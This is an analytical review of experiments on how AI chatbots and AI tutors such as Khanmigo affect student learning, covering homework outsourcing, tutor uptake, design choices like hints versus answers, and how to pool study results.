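Difference-in-differences also assumes that users and non-users would have followed parallel paths without AI. Before students started using it, the two groups' averages moved together and differed by only about 0.2 percent. But the comparison could still mislead if something else happened to students just as they started. Demombynes, of the World Bank, gives the example of parents who leave to work in another city, which might lead their child both to turn to AI and to fall behind in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students without AI ever lost more than 20 percent in six months, so events like this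 can't be common enough to explain the result. Demombynes accepts that such events probably played a very minor role.

By the end, only about one in five students had never used AI, and teenagers who avoid something most of their classmates use may differ from them in ways that school records don't capture. The differences in recorded traits, such as family income, sex and earlier scores, were small. Some students may also have used AI and denied it in a survey that came from their teachers, so the true loss may be larger than the estimate. The researchers checked whether AI users had affected their classmates, for instance by leading teachers to write easier exams. The loss was about 23 percent on exams that were identical across the county, and non-users' scores didn't depend on how many of their classmates used AI.

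The size of the effect is harder to accept. A 20 percent loss on monthly exams equals 1.4 SD, about fourteen times the typical effect in education trials. Part of the explanation is that the researchers averaged each student's scores across subjects before measuring the spread. A student who does badly in physics may do well in history, so averages vary less from student to student than scores in one subject do. If a student's scores in *k* subjects each have a standard deviation of *s*, and any two subjects have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the average is

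*s* × √((1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*)

In this county, the standard deviation was about 28 points in a typical subject but only 14.7 for the average of all subjects. AI lowered scores in every subject, so the average fell by about as much as a single subject would. The researchers divided this fall of 20 by 14.7, about half the standard deviation of a typical subject, which gives 1.4 SD. In math alone, the loss was 22 percent and the standard deviation was 26.2, which gives 0.84 SD. The math figure is fairer to compare with other studies, because most of them test a single subject.

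By the same formula, the average of eight subjects can have a standard deviation as low as 14.7 only if the correlation between subjects is about 0.17. A correlation of 0.5 or more would be normal, because students who are good at one subject are usually good at others. At 0.5, the standard deviation of the average would be about 21 and the loss just under 1 SD. The low correlation doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the data, but it is a good reason to want the same analysis from another county before relying on the exact numbers.

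Even 0.84 SD is a very large loss to attribute to homework, because the researchers estimate that users spent only 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on it, or 5 to 6 percent of their total study time. They suggest that practice teaches more per hour than other studying, that students who skip it follow less of the next lesson, and that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other work too. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers didn't test them separately. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, adds that the study gives little insight into the quality of the exams. The schools' own teachers wrote the monthly ones.

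The direction of the Chinese result is therefore more reliable than its size. Homework times in the Chinese study fell by about as much as they did on ALEKS, and exam scores also fell after free use of a chatbot in Turkey. The loss may be shrinking. Students who had used AI for five months were about 25 percent behind in early 2023 and about 16 percent behind by June 2025, perhaps because students and teachers were adapting.

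### The students who kept up their homework time

The Chinese study set off an argument about the minority who used AI and didn't fall behind. In *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, Riley (2026) sees the study as evidence of mass harm. Older educational software often failed because students wouldn't use it, but they took up chatbots without urging. Riley calls the result the "50 percent problem," after the share of users who fully outsourced their homework.

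That half refers to students who had used AI for more than five months. Since about 80 percent of the county's students used AI, and many had started recently, fewer than 40 percent of all students were outsourcing fully. Riley also describes the losses of 24 and 18 percent on the entrance exams as a fall in overall student performance, but they apply only to students who had used AI for two years or more. The average user lost about 7 percent on those exams. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average on monthly exams by 9.9 percent by June 2025.

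The reply to Riley uses the same data but focuses on users who spent 50 to 65 minutes per assignment, about as long as students without AI. The two groups had similar exam scores. The AI users had higher homework scores, so they were probably using AI for homework, and they hadn't been better students beforehand. Miller (2026), in *AI's learning penalty is avoidable*, concludes that AI doesn't have to shortcut learning. Sheremeta concludes that students' effort made the difference, not the tool. Henkel puts the share of users who avoided a drop at around one in five.

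This is a fair description of students who spent equal time on homework, but it is weak evidence of how AI affects a typical teenager. If AI harms learning by leading students to work less, comparing only those students leaves out the harm. Strömberg and colleagues themselves warn against reading the link between homework time and exam scores as cause and effect. AI users who kept up their homework time may have had stricter parents or known better how to study with a chatbot.

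These students didn't gain anything on their exams either, even though they were the most careful users. Their homework improved, but they learned about as much per hour as students with no AI. The Turkish trial also suggests that time alone doesn't protect students, since those with GPT Base had sessions as long as everyone else's and still did worse.

Riley and his critics could both be right, because a student can probably use a chatbot without learning less, but most students left to themselves don't use it that way. In China, too, tutoring apps were often free or cheap, but most students chose general-purpose chatbots anyway. Strömberg and colleagues propose telling students how much learning they lose by outsourcing their work, giving more weight to in-person exams, and having parents and teachers monitor how long students work instead of their scores. They doubt that requiring a set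 amount of homework time would be enough if students don't know how to learn with AI. A student could also leave an assignment open for an hour and then paste in the answers.

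## The case that most students barely use AI tutors

The teenagers in the Chinese county started using chatbots without being urged to because chatbots saved them work. An AI tutor that doesn't give answers doesn't save them work, so some researchers expect most students to ignore it. On this third view, an AI tutor is another piece of practice software. It produces small gains if students do the practice, and being able to chat with it adds little because few students ever start a conversation.

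### What practice software achieved before chatbots

Field experiments with math practice programs usually find gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD, according to a 2020 review by Escueta and colleagues. Vendors often report gains at or above the top of that range. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) explains that these gains are for only the students who used the program as recommended. In 2022, Khan Academy's researchers reported a gain of 0.26 SD across 99 school districts, but only for the 4.7 percent of students who used the program for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week. If the other 95 percent had gained nothing, the average gain would have been about 0.01 SD. Holt found the same pattern in studies of i-Ready, DreamBox and IXL, which reported gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD.

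Even the 0.26 SD may partly reflect the motivation of students who choose to practice more. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of a program called Zearn were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in richer parts of the city. The Khan Academy study found no such pattern.

An AI tutor could improve on this record by getting students to practice more or by helping them learn more from each hour of practice.

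### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe what they believe is the largest and longest experiment on an AI tutor in public schools. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, middle school students who are behind in math attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each of 18 schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, from fall 2024 to spring 2026. Across the schools, 28 grades were assigned to the program and 25 were not.

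The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. In 14 of the 18 schools, teachers used programs such as Waggle and IXL in those lessons, either alone or alongside small-group teaching.

The district gives every student a standardized math test called MAP each term. Students in the chosen grades gained 1.3 more national percentile ranks per term than the others, or about 0.06 SD over a school year. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practiced more. The second-year gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

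The result is barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and it just misses significance under a stricter method suited to a small number of groups. Khan Academy also uses students' MAP scores to pick their exercises, so the test and the practice are closely matched. The researchers plan to add results from Tennessee's state exam, which has no link to Khan Academy and will be a better check.

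These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include many students who were no longer in the sessions. Students leave remedial math when they catch up, and 40 percent of the sample had left the program by the last term. The researchers kept these students in the sample because dropping them would have removed the students who had improved most. Dividing the second year's gain by the share of time students spent in the program, about 60 percent, gives 0.14 SD for a full year of participation.

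Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, thinks 0.14 is the number that matters. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he points out that the program had to beat rival software in most schools, which is harder than beating no program at all. He is right, and districts also have to choose between programs. But he describes 0.14 as the gain of students who stayed in the sessions all year, and the researchers didn't measure those students separately. They scaled up the average by assuming that the program did nothing for students once they had left. If the students who left kept some of the benefit, the true gain for those who stayed is lower than 0.14.

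The program cost about $15 per student per year, because the district was already paying for the sessions. Human tutoring produces larger gains but costs hundreds of times as much. A small gain is worth the price for a district that already runs remedial sessions, although other districts would not have the research team's support.

### Practice or conversation

Oreopoulos and Low think that the practice produced the gain and that Khanmigo contributed little, partly because the gain is about what they would have expected without AI. Students in the program averaged 10.8 hours on Khan Academy in the second year. Eames and colleagues (2026) had estimated that an hour of practice on Khan Academy without the tutor adds 0.0047 SD on average, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where students master skills most efficiently. At those rates, 10.8 hours would add between 0.05 and 0.09 SD, and the gain in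 the trial was 0.08 SD.

Despite this match, the tutor may have helped. Eames and colleagues found that weaker students gain less per hour, so remedial students should have landed near the bottom of the predicted range, but they landed near the top. Oreopoulos and Low credit the supervised sessions, but Khanmigo could be part of the reason. The second-year estimate is also too imprecise to settle the question, because the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.16 SD.

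The researchers also compared students within the program. Those who mastered more skills per week had higher test scores, but the number of chats with Khanmigo made no difference after accounting for skills mastered. This is weaker evidence against Khanmigo than it looks, because any benefit would presumably come from helping students master skills, and holding mastery constant removes that benefit. Students may also chat more because they are struggling.

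The most convincing reason is simply that students hardly used the tutor, so it had little opportunity to help them.

The trial cannot separate the tutor's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Students in the chosen grades got Khanmigo, a different practice program, and exercises matched to their test scores. Separating these effects would have required a third set of grades with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo. News coverage has tended to skip this point. In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) reports that Khanmigo did not improve math performance beyond Khan Academy practice alone, but no group in the trial had Khan Academy alone. The trial found no sign that the tutor helped, which is a weaker claim than Barshay's.

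### What students typed

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched students' messages to their exercise records. The data cover 563 students and about 100,000 exercises, including about 56,000 in which the student made a mistake.

Ninety-six percent of the students wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days she practiced, and in only 17 percent of the exercises in which she made a mistake. Students who wrote after a mistake sent a median of three messages. The researchers sorted the messages into five kinds and slightly altered the examples here to protect students' privacy.

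| Kind of message | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's own question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| A math question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| A minimal reply or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Anything unrelated to the math | 9.3% | A request for an essay on the history of pizza |

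The average student sent about 170 messages over the school year, and only about 24 of them, less than one a week, contained a question or some reasoning. The bare answers are harder to judge. Khanmigo teaches through questions, so a student who replies "6 x 8" when prompted to explain how she got 48 is using it as intended, and some of those exchanges may well have helped her.

These students had more encouragement than most, because they practiced during school with an adult in the room and a "Tutor Me" button on the screen. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* (2026) reports that only about 15 percent of all students with access to Khanmigo engage with it.

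### Why students don't ask for help

A student has to notice that she is confused, decide that the problem is worth more time, and put her confusion into words before a tutor like Khanmigo can help her. Students who are behind in math are likely to find each of these steps harder than their classmates do.

A student who has learned a wrong method often thinks she understands, so she has difficulty noticing her misunderstanding. When the program marks her answer wrong, she may blame carelessness and try another number.

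Asking for help also takes effort now, while the benefit comes later, if at all. People tend to give too much weight to the immediate effort, which economists call present bias, and a single mistake is easy to let go. One student in Tennessee told Khanmigo to just give the answer, because the question was already marked wrong and there was no point in doing it again. That makes sense if the goal is to get through the session. Some software also penalizes students for using help. Holt describes a class in which few students watched the explanatory videos because the program counted each one as a hint and took off points.

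The last difficulty is that students struggle to ask the tutor good questions. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, says that students "aren't great at asking questions well," according to Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* (2026). A student who is lost may type only "idk", while one who knows she has confused area with perimeter can ask a good question but hardly needs the tutor. Khan compares the tutor to a man who sits at the back of a class and waits for students to come to him. Most won't, and he now calls Khanmigo "a non-event" for many students.

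Supporters of AI tutors hoped that students who hide their confusion from classmates would admit it to a program. Embarrassment probably keeps some students from raising their hands, but the Tennessee messages suggest that removing it isn't enough to get them to say they're confused.

### Tutors that don't wait for a question

To get students to use Khanmigo more, Khan Academy changed the program on January 29, 2026, during the Tennessee trial, so that the chat window opened by itself soon after an exercise loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo, either overall or after mistakes, or in how many messages they sent once they had started.

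Students can easily ignore an open window, however, and a later redesign goes further. Khan writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that Khanmigo now asks students to explain how they got an answer, so they no longer have to realize they need help. Students can still decline to reply. Khan Academy's partner districts only began using the redesign widely in the 2026–27 school year, so it is too early for evidence on test scores.

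Khan Academy has published results from about 20 smaller product tests that it ran between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that students did better on the next problem when Khanmigo had a summary of their recent work (up 3.4 percent) or offered to review an earlier skill they had missed (up 2.7 percent). Giving the tutor examples of related problems had no effect. According to Khan Academy's methods paper, *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), the measure counts only students who have just used Khanmigo and then try another problem in the same session. Most of the tests also assigned conversations rather than students to each version, so the same student could use both. The tests can show that conversations have become more useful, but not that more students are using Khanmigo or that they remember the material a month later.

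*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a more proactive tutor in the same county. More than 6,000 middle school students used NUMI, a math program the researchers built, for one class period in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned some students an AI tutor that, without being asked, started a step-by-step walkthrough after a mistake. The others had the same videos and problems but saw a worked solution instead. Unlike the Khanmigo trial, this study compared students with and without the AI tutor on the same practice program.

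The researchers also required some students, chosen at random, to get three problems in a row right before moving on, which gave them a reason to understand their mistakes. Under this rule, students with the tutor used an average of 2.3 walkthroughs, and 42 percent typed at least one real message about the math during the single class period. After a mistake, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next problem right than students without the tutor. But they took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer and got through fewer problems.

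A week later, 40.2 percent of the students with the tutor correctly answered a question like the ones in their first exercise, compared with 37.0 percent of those without it. If the tutor had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. Among students who didn't have to get three right in a row, the tutor made almost no difference. Walker and colleagues fairly count this as a trial with no significant overall improvement. But the three-point gain from one class period is about as large as the gain from the practice itself, so it would be worth repeating the trial over a whole term.

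### Encouragement from people

Schools could also have a person get students to use the AI tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials of this approach with 355 elementary school students, most of them from poor families. Every student was supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI reading tutor. Some worked alone, and others worked in small groups with a human tutor who kept them motivated and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The human tutors were after-school staff in one district and middle school students in the other.

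Of the children working alone, 39 percent in one district and 47 percent in the other never used the program. Including them, average use was about 2 and 5 minutes a week, while the vendor says students start to benefit at around 30. With human tutors, children used the program about one more minute a week in the first district and more than four more in the second, and they read 71 and 80 percent more stories. Their reading scores did not improve. The extra time totaled about 22 minutes per child in the first district and 98 in the second over the whole trial, which is too little to expect a measurable gain. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson said the result doesn't necessarily mean AI tutoring fails, because students never came close to using it enough.

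These children used the program in only four or five weeks of trials that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. Whether a six-year-old logs on depends largely on adults, so in many weeks the sessions probably didn't happen as planned. In Tennessee, by contrast, students attended the sessions and did the practice but still didn't ask for help. A school can fix missed sessions with a better schedule, but that won't get students to ask for help.

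In both reading trials, the children who logged on tended to be the stronger readers, so the program mostly didn't reach those who needed it. Susanna Loeb, a co-author of the reading study who directs a Stanford center on tutoring, told LA School Report that researchers' "biggest finding is that the take-up is very low."

### Why the same students use chatbots for homework

Few students will talk to an AI tutor, even if most teenagers use AI for schoolwork, partly because tutors take more time than chatbots. Chatbots shortened homework for students in the Chinese county, whereas the tutor in the NUMI trial added almost three minutes to the time students took to recover from each mistake. A student who wants to finish sooner will use the chatbot and avoid the tutor.

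The rewards differ too. Homework usually counts toward a grade, so a copied answer can raise it. A wrong answer in a practice session matters little, and the student can guess again. Some of the Tennessee students asked Khanmigo for the answer, as they would ask ChatGPT. It refused, and they had little reason to keep using it.

Oreopoulos attributes the difference to motivation. He told Chalkbeat that a motivated student can already use the technology as a good tutor, but that most students don't. In the trials where AI tutors raised scores, students had a proctor, a teacher or a certificate to keep them working, which fits his explanation.

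If students barely use AI tutors, buying one may do little to keep them away from ordinary chatbots. Peggy Buffington, the superintendent in Hobart, Indiana, prefers Khanmigo to the commercial products students would otherwise use, because they can get homework help at home and "it won't give them the answer." But a student who wants the answer can open another app. Kristen Musall, who teaches geometry at Hobart's high school, has stopped using Khanmigo in class. A few of her most advanced students have used AI to learn new topics, but as far as she can tell, more students use it just to find answers.

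## Whether the design and use of a tool decide what students learn

Supporters of AI tutors argue that any harm comes from how students use a chatbot or how its developers set it up, so better design can prevent it. Critics reply that most students will take the answer if a program supplies it, so the tool will cause harm unless someone restricts it. People who hold the third view care less about this dispute because they expect students to ignore a restricted tool.

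The Turkish math trial gives some support to the idea that a tool's design affects learning, because GPT Base lowered exam scores and GPT Tutor didn't. But GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had teachers' input, so the trial can't show which of these prevented the drop in scores. Other experiments have separated some of these features, and one has tested an ordinary chatbot under tighter control.

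### Learning about gene editing with and without ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes, economists at Middlebury College in Vermont, ran their experiment on 211 of the college's undergraduates in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone got the same short introductory reading for their topic. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of two computer labs, then randomly chose which lab could use ChatGPT. Students in the other lab could search the web but not use AI.

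Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later they took a ten-question test and wrote a second essay, again without help. The researchers hadn't told them to expect more tests.

Students who could use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the other group, which averaged 56.3 percent. The gain is 0.28 SD, with a p-value of 0.021, so chance would produce a gap this large in about 2 of 100 experiments if ChatGPT made no difference. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 SD, but the p-value was 0.068, slightly above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Each gap is less than half a question per student. These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include the roughly 30 percent of students with access to ChatGPT who didn't use it. For those who did, the estimated gains are 0.41 SD on the immediate test and 0.30 SD a week later.

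About 11 percent of the students in the ChatGPT lab later admitted using forbidden help on the immediate test, compared with 1 percent in the other lab. Leaving out everyone who admitted it lowers the gain on that test to 0.15 SD. The researchers found no cheating on the second test, so the gain a week later is more trustworthy, although it is less certain statistically.

The essay results support the same conclusion. Graders rated the ChatGPT group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, but a detector flagged well over a quarter of their text as AI-written. The group's second essays contained almost no AI text and were still rated 0.24 SD higher (p = 0.083). Both groups had worked for about the same time, but students with ChatGPT had spent less of it writing and more reading and searching.

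An ordinary chatbot helped students learn in the Middlebury trial and harmed learning in the Turkish one, though both trials gave their two groups equal time. The task probably explains much of the difference. The Turkish students were practicing how to solve problems, and GPT Base could solve them. The Middlebury students lacked basic facts and ideas about their topic, and a chatbot can supply those without doing the reasoning for the student. They were also strong students, with an average SAT score of 1386, and each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes, an incentive that homework seldom offers.

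### Students who wanted an explanation and students who wanted an essay

A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students who had used it by how they used it. Sixty-one percent only asked for explanations or comments on their own work, 9 percent only had it do the work, and 27 percent did both. The rest chatted off topic. The table compares the three main groups with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

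| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| To explain and write | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| To write | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays but showed no learning benefit a week later. Critics of outsourcing would predict this result, but students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the comparison isn't causal. Even without AI, the students who delegated might have learned less than the others, or more, since they started out knowing more about their topics (43 percent correct on a test before the session, compared with 27 percent for those who asked for explanations).

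This group also had only seven students, so their true test result a week later could plausibly be anywhere from 1 standard deviation below the students without AI to half a standard deviation above. The sorting is uncertain, because an AI model that read the same conversations put 18 students in this group. The 20 students who had ChatGPT both explain and write did about as well on the tests as those who only asked for explanations, so letting AI write some of the text may do little harm to a student who is also asking questions.

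Contractor and Reyes point to a similar pattern in an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which software developers had to learn an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). Those who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Among the AI users, those who had the assistant explain its code did better than those who simply delegated or kept asking it to fix errors. The developers chose their own approach, so this comparison has the same weakness. The overall loss fits the idea that the task matters, because an AI assistant can write working code just as GPT Base could solve a math problem.

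### What a student gains from tutoring and loses by delegating

Contractor and Reyes built a mathematical model to explain how one tool can produce both results. In the model, a student divides her effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. She learns from both, but she also wants a good grade on the essay. AI can explain what she reads, so she learns more from the same amount of research. It can also write the essay, so she no longer needs to work for the grade.

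In a made-up example, the student working without AI puts 8 units of effort into research and 12 into writing, and learns one fact per unit, or 20 in total.

- **She has AI explain things.** She now learns 1.5 facts per unit of research. Since research pays better, she raises it to 12 units and still does 12 of writing. She learns 18 + 12 = 30 facts, a gain of 10.
- **She also has AI write the essay.** What she knows no longer affects her grade, so she cuts research to 6 units and writing to 4, mostly notes for her own interest. She learns 9 + 4 = 13 facts, a loss of 7 compared with no AI.

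She therefore learns 17 fewer facts if she delegates the essay. She would have learned twelve of these through her own work even without AI, and the other five are half of what she gained from the explanations. If every student in a class followed these numbers, the class would learn more on average with AI than without it as long as fewer than about 59 percent of them delegated, and less if more did. The same chatbot could then show a benefit in a trial at a college where few students delegate, and harm in a study of teenagers who mostly delegate their homework.

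In the model, a student is more likely to delegate if she cares little about the knowledge, has other uses for her time, or can get a good essay from AI. She may even hand in an AI essay worse than one she would write herself, because it saves effort. Better AI can make delegating more attractive by writing better essays, or less attractive by tutoring better. Students may also misjudge the benefit of using AI. Those without AI guessed that ChatGPT would have raised their second test score by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured gain.

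The researchers wrote the model to fit results they already had, so the fit is not strong evidence for it. The model correctly predicted that the benefits of delegating would vanish a week later, but only for those seven students.

### When students can finish early

The 35-minute limit lets the experiment measure how much students learn in a given amount of time. Students averaged nearly 33 minutes with or without ChatGPT, and had little reason to hurry because they couldn't leave early. At home, saving time is much of AI's appeal, and a student who learns faster but stops sooner can learn less overall.

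A rough estimate from published numbers suggests that students who learn faster with AI can still learn less overall if they study for less time. A session without AI raised Middlebury students' test scores by 1.02 SD, and ChatGPT added 0.28 SD, so they learned about 28 percent more in the same time. In the Chinese county, students' average homework time fell from 64 to about 45 minutes. If learning is proportional to time, a student who learned 28 percent more per minute but worked only 45 minutes would learn about 10 percent less than before. Walker and colleagues report that the Brazilian business students who remembered less after studying with ChatGPT had prepared for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for their classmates. With that difference in study time, a student who learned 28 percent more per hour would still learn almost 30 percent less than a classmate.

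Learning isn't exactly proportional to time, because students usually learn more in the first half hour on a topic than in the second. Students could also spend the saved time studying something else. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

### Hints or answers

To find out whether the way students use AI causes the difference in learning, researchers have to assign students at random to different ways of using it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave learners the same AI tool but steered some of them toward doing their own thinking. In four, the steered learners did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The Turkish trial is one of these (0.18 SD), and the others used written guidance, a set sequence of prompts, or a requirement to take notes. In one of the two exceptions (Franco and colleagues,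 2026), written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores.

*Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether hints teach more than answers. The trial recruited 199 American college students, with an average age of about 32, through a website that pays people to take part in studies. The students worked through 13 tasks on combining words and pictures in teaching materials. After each attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave one group the correct answer with an explanation. It first gave the other group encouragement and a hint, and showed them the explained answer only if they were still wrong.

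The group that got the answers scored 11.24 out of 20 on the later test, and the group that got hints first scored 10.40 (p = 0.02), a difference of about 0.3 SD. Students who got hints felt more encouraged and independent and reported more mental effort, but they learned less. Eight of the 13 tasks were multiple choice, so a student could respond to a hint by clicking another option. The researchers found that students who needed three or more attempts on many tasks had lower test scores, perhaps because they were guessing or struggling.

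Nobody in either of Cao's groups saw an answer before trying the task, whereas students using GPT Base in the Turkish trial could get the solution without trying. It is therefore misleading for Walker and colleagues to liken Cao's immediate answers to those of a general-purpose chatbot and contrast the result with the Turkish trial. The two trials are compatible if the important thing is that students try first, after which a clear explanation may teach them as much as a hint, or more. Cao's test also came immediately after practice, and extra effort is supposed to help students remember later, so the hints might have done better on a test a month later.

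Students seem to benefit from seeing a chatbot's explanation as well as its answer. Blasco and Charisi (2025) gave high school students in Belgium and Spain a chatbot that either showed its reasoning step by step or gave only the solution, and the students who saw the reasoning did better.

### Trying first, added prompts and the rule of three in a row

There is little evidence from direct tests that students learn more when a tool makes them try a problem first. In a trial by Singh and colleagues (2026), 97 American graduate students did a debugging exercise. One group could ask GPT-4 for help at any time, a second only after submitting their own attempt, and a third not at all. The students who had to try first did better on the exercise than those without AI, but the three groups did about equally well on the test afterward.

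Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a waiting period with 334 university students who had 25 minutes to study economics for an exam. Students who could use an AI tutor from the start did better than those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes, and both groups did better than students with only the textbook. However, students spent the wait reading rather than attempting problems, and it took up 40 percent of the session. In a trial in Spain, by contrast, students scored higher when software controlled their access to a chatbot than when they could use it freely.

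Adding study advice to a chatbot has done no better. Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support* (2026) with 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 who were studying physics or English. Some used ordinary ChatGPT, while others used a version with added prompts about either why the material was useful or how to study it. Neither kind of prompt improved students' knowledge, effort or interest, and the study strategy prompts made the material seem less relevant to them.

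Many of these trials are too small to rule out a useful effect. A trial with 100 students per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 SD, but will usually miss a difference of 0.2 SD. Singh's trial had about 32 students per group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 SD or more, which is seven times the typical effect in education trials. When a trial finds "no significant difference" between two versions of a tutor, it is therefore usually still unclear which is better.

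The NUMI trial in Tennessee, which tested the rule of three correct answers in a row, was large enough to be more informative. Oreopoulos and colleagues reasoned that the rule would discourage copying, because a student who relies on the tutor for one problem still has to solve the next one alone. In the first exercise, the rule led students to complete 4.6 more questions but only 1.2 more correctly, which suggests a good deal of guessing. On its own, the rule didn't clearly raise scores a week later.

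The three-point gain among students with both the rule and the tutor didn't extend to a question on material they hadn't practiced. This suggests they weren't simply better at math, since they would then have done better on both questions. But the trial tested many combinations of group and question, so one borderline result could easily be luck.

Students' skill with AI may matter as much as the tool's design. Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 undergraduates, most of them in engineering, study machine learning for three days with ChatGPT or with other resources. Walker and colleagues report that those with ChatGPT learned more, and that students who were better at writing prompts and checking the replies gained the most. Grades and prior knowledge made no difference to the gain. Because this skill was not randomly assigned, something else, such as patience, may explain the larger gains. The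 trial also gave some beginners a map of the main concepts and a suggested order of study, which seems to have helped a little.

### Tools that professors designed themselves

The largest trial of design let teachers design the tools. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, recruited 42 instructors of statistics, data analysis and similar subjects, who taught about 7,200 students. Each instructor proposed an AI tool for the course, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got it right away and which waited at least a term. The instructors built coaches that ask questions, practice tutors, simulated business meetings and course guides, and most of them required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer.

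Li and colleagues compared each class's scores on proctored exams, where students couldn't use AI, with scores from earlier terms. Classes with the new tools gained 0.32 SD more than the others (p = 0.019), though the true gain could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 SD. This is an impressive result for entire courses, especially as students in the comparison classes could use ChatGPT on their own. It is also a little puzzling, since attendance, homework and similar measures of effort didn't change and many students hardly used the tools. One professor said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once."

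Li and colleagues credit their result to the instructors' knowledge of their own students, and contrast it with the harm found in trials of standard tools. Their trial can't support this explanation, because no class got a standard tool. The instructors had all volunteered, and those with a new tool may have put more care into the whole course. Li and colleagues also say that the trial is too small to tell which of the 33 kinds of tool worked.

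### What an experiment would have to compare

There is fairly strong evidence that a chatbot that gives students the answers to practice problems can lower what they learn, and that a version with teachers' guidance and no answers can prevent the loss. The evidence is much weaker for the popular belief that hints teach more than explained answers, and for the idea that general study advice will turn a chatbot into a good tutor. Students likely learn more by asking a chatbot for explanations than by having it do the work. Most of the evidence supports this, but much of it comes from students who chose for themselves how to use the chatbot.

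A better experiment would run for a full term in one course and randomly assign students to four groups. One group would get no tool, and another would get an ordinary chatbot. The other two would get the same chatbot but would have to try each problem before using it. The chatbot would then explain the answer to one of these groups and give the other only hints. Students would spend as long on homework as they liked, and the researchers would record the time. Everyone would take a closed-book exam at the end of the term and another several months later.

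The study would need about 1,570 students per group, or more than 6,000 in total, to reliably detect a difference of 0.10 SD between any two groups. It would need even more if the researchers assigned whole classes to groups, but the NUMI and university trials show that such numbers are possible. The researchers could also vary how much of the grade depends on exams, since the model predicts that students will delegate less when they need the knowledge themselves.

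## What the studies show when they are combined

Nobody has run an experiment like that yet, so researchers have tried to find an answer by combining existing studies. Some average the results, and others sort the studies by what they found. Either way, the answer depends heavily on which studies they include.

### How pooling works

To pool studies, a researcher takes a weighted average of their effects, measured in standard deviations (SD). The simplest weight is 1 divided by the square of the study's standard error, which measures how far the result is likely to be off by chance. A study with half the standard error of another therefore gets four times the weight.

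| Trial | Effect (SD) | Standard error | Simple weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial of an AI tutor | +0.5 | 0.2 | 25 | 6.6 |
| Larger trial of an AI tutor | +0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 8.2 |
| Trial of a chatbot for homework | −0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 8.2 |

With the simple weights, the average is (25 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.3 − 100 × 0.2) / 225, or 0.10 SD. This assumes that AI had the same true effect in all three trials and that the results differ only by chance. But the last two results are 0.5 SD apart, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap when the standard errors are only 0.1.

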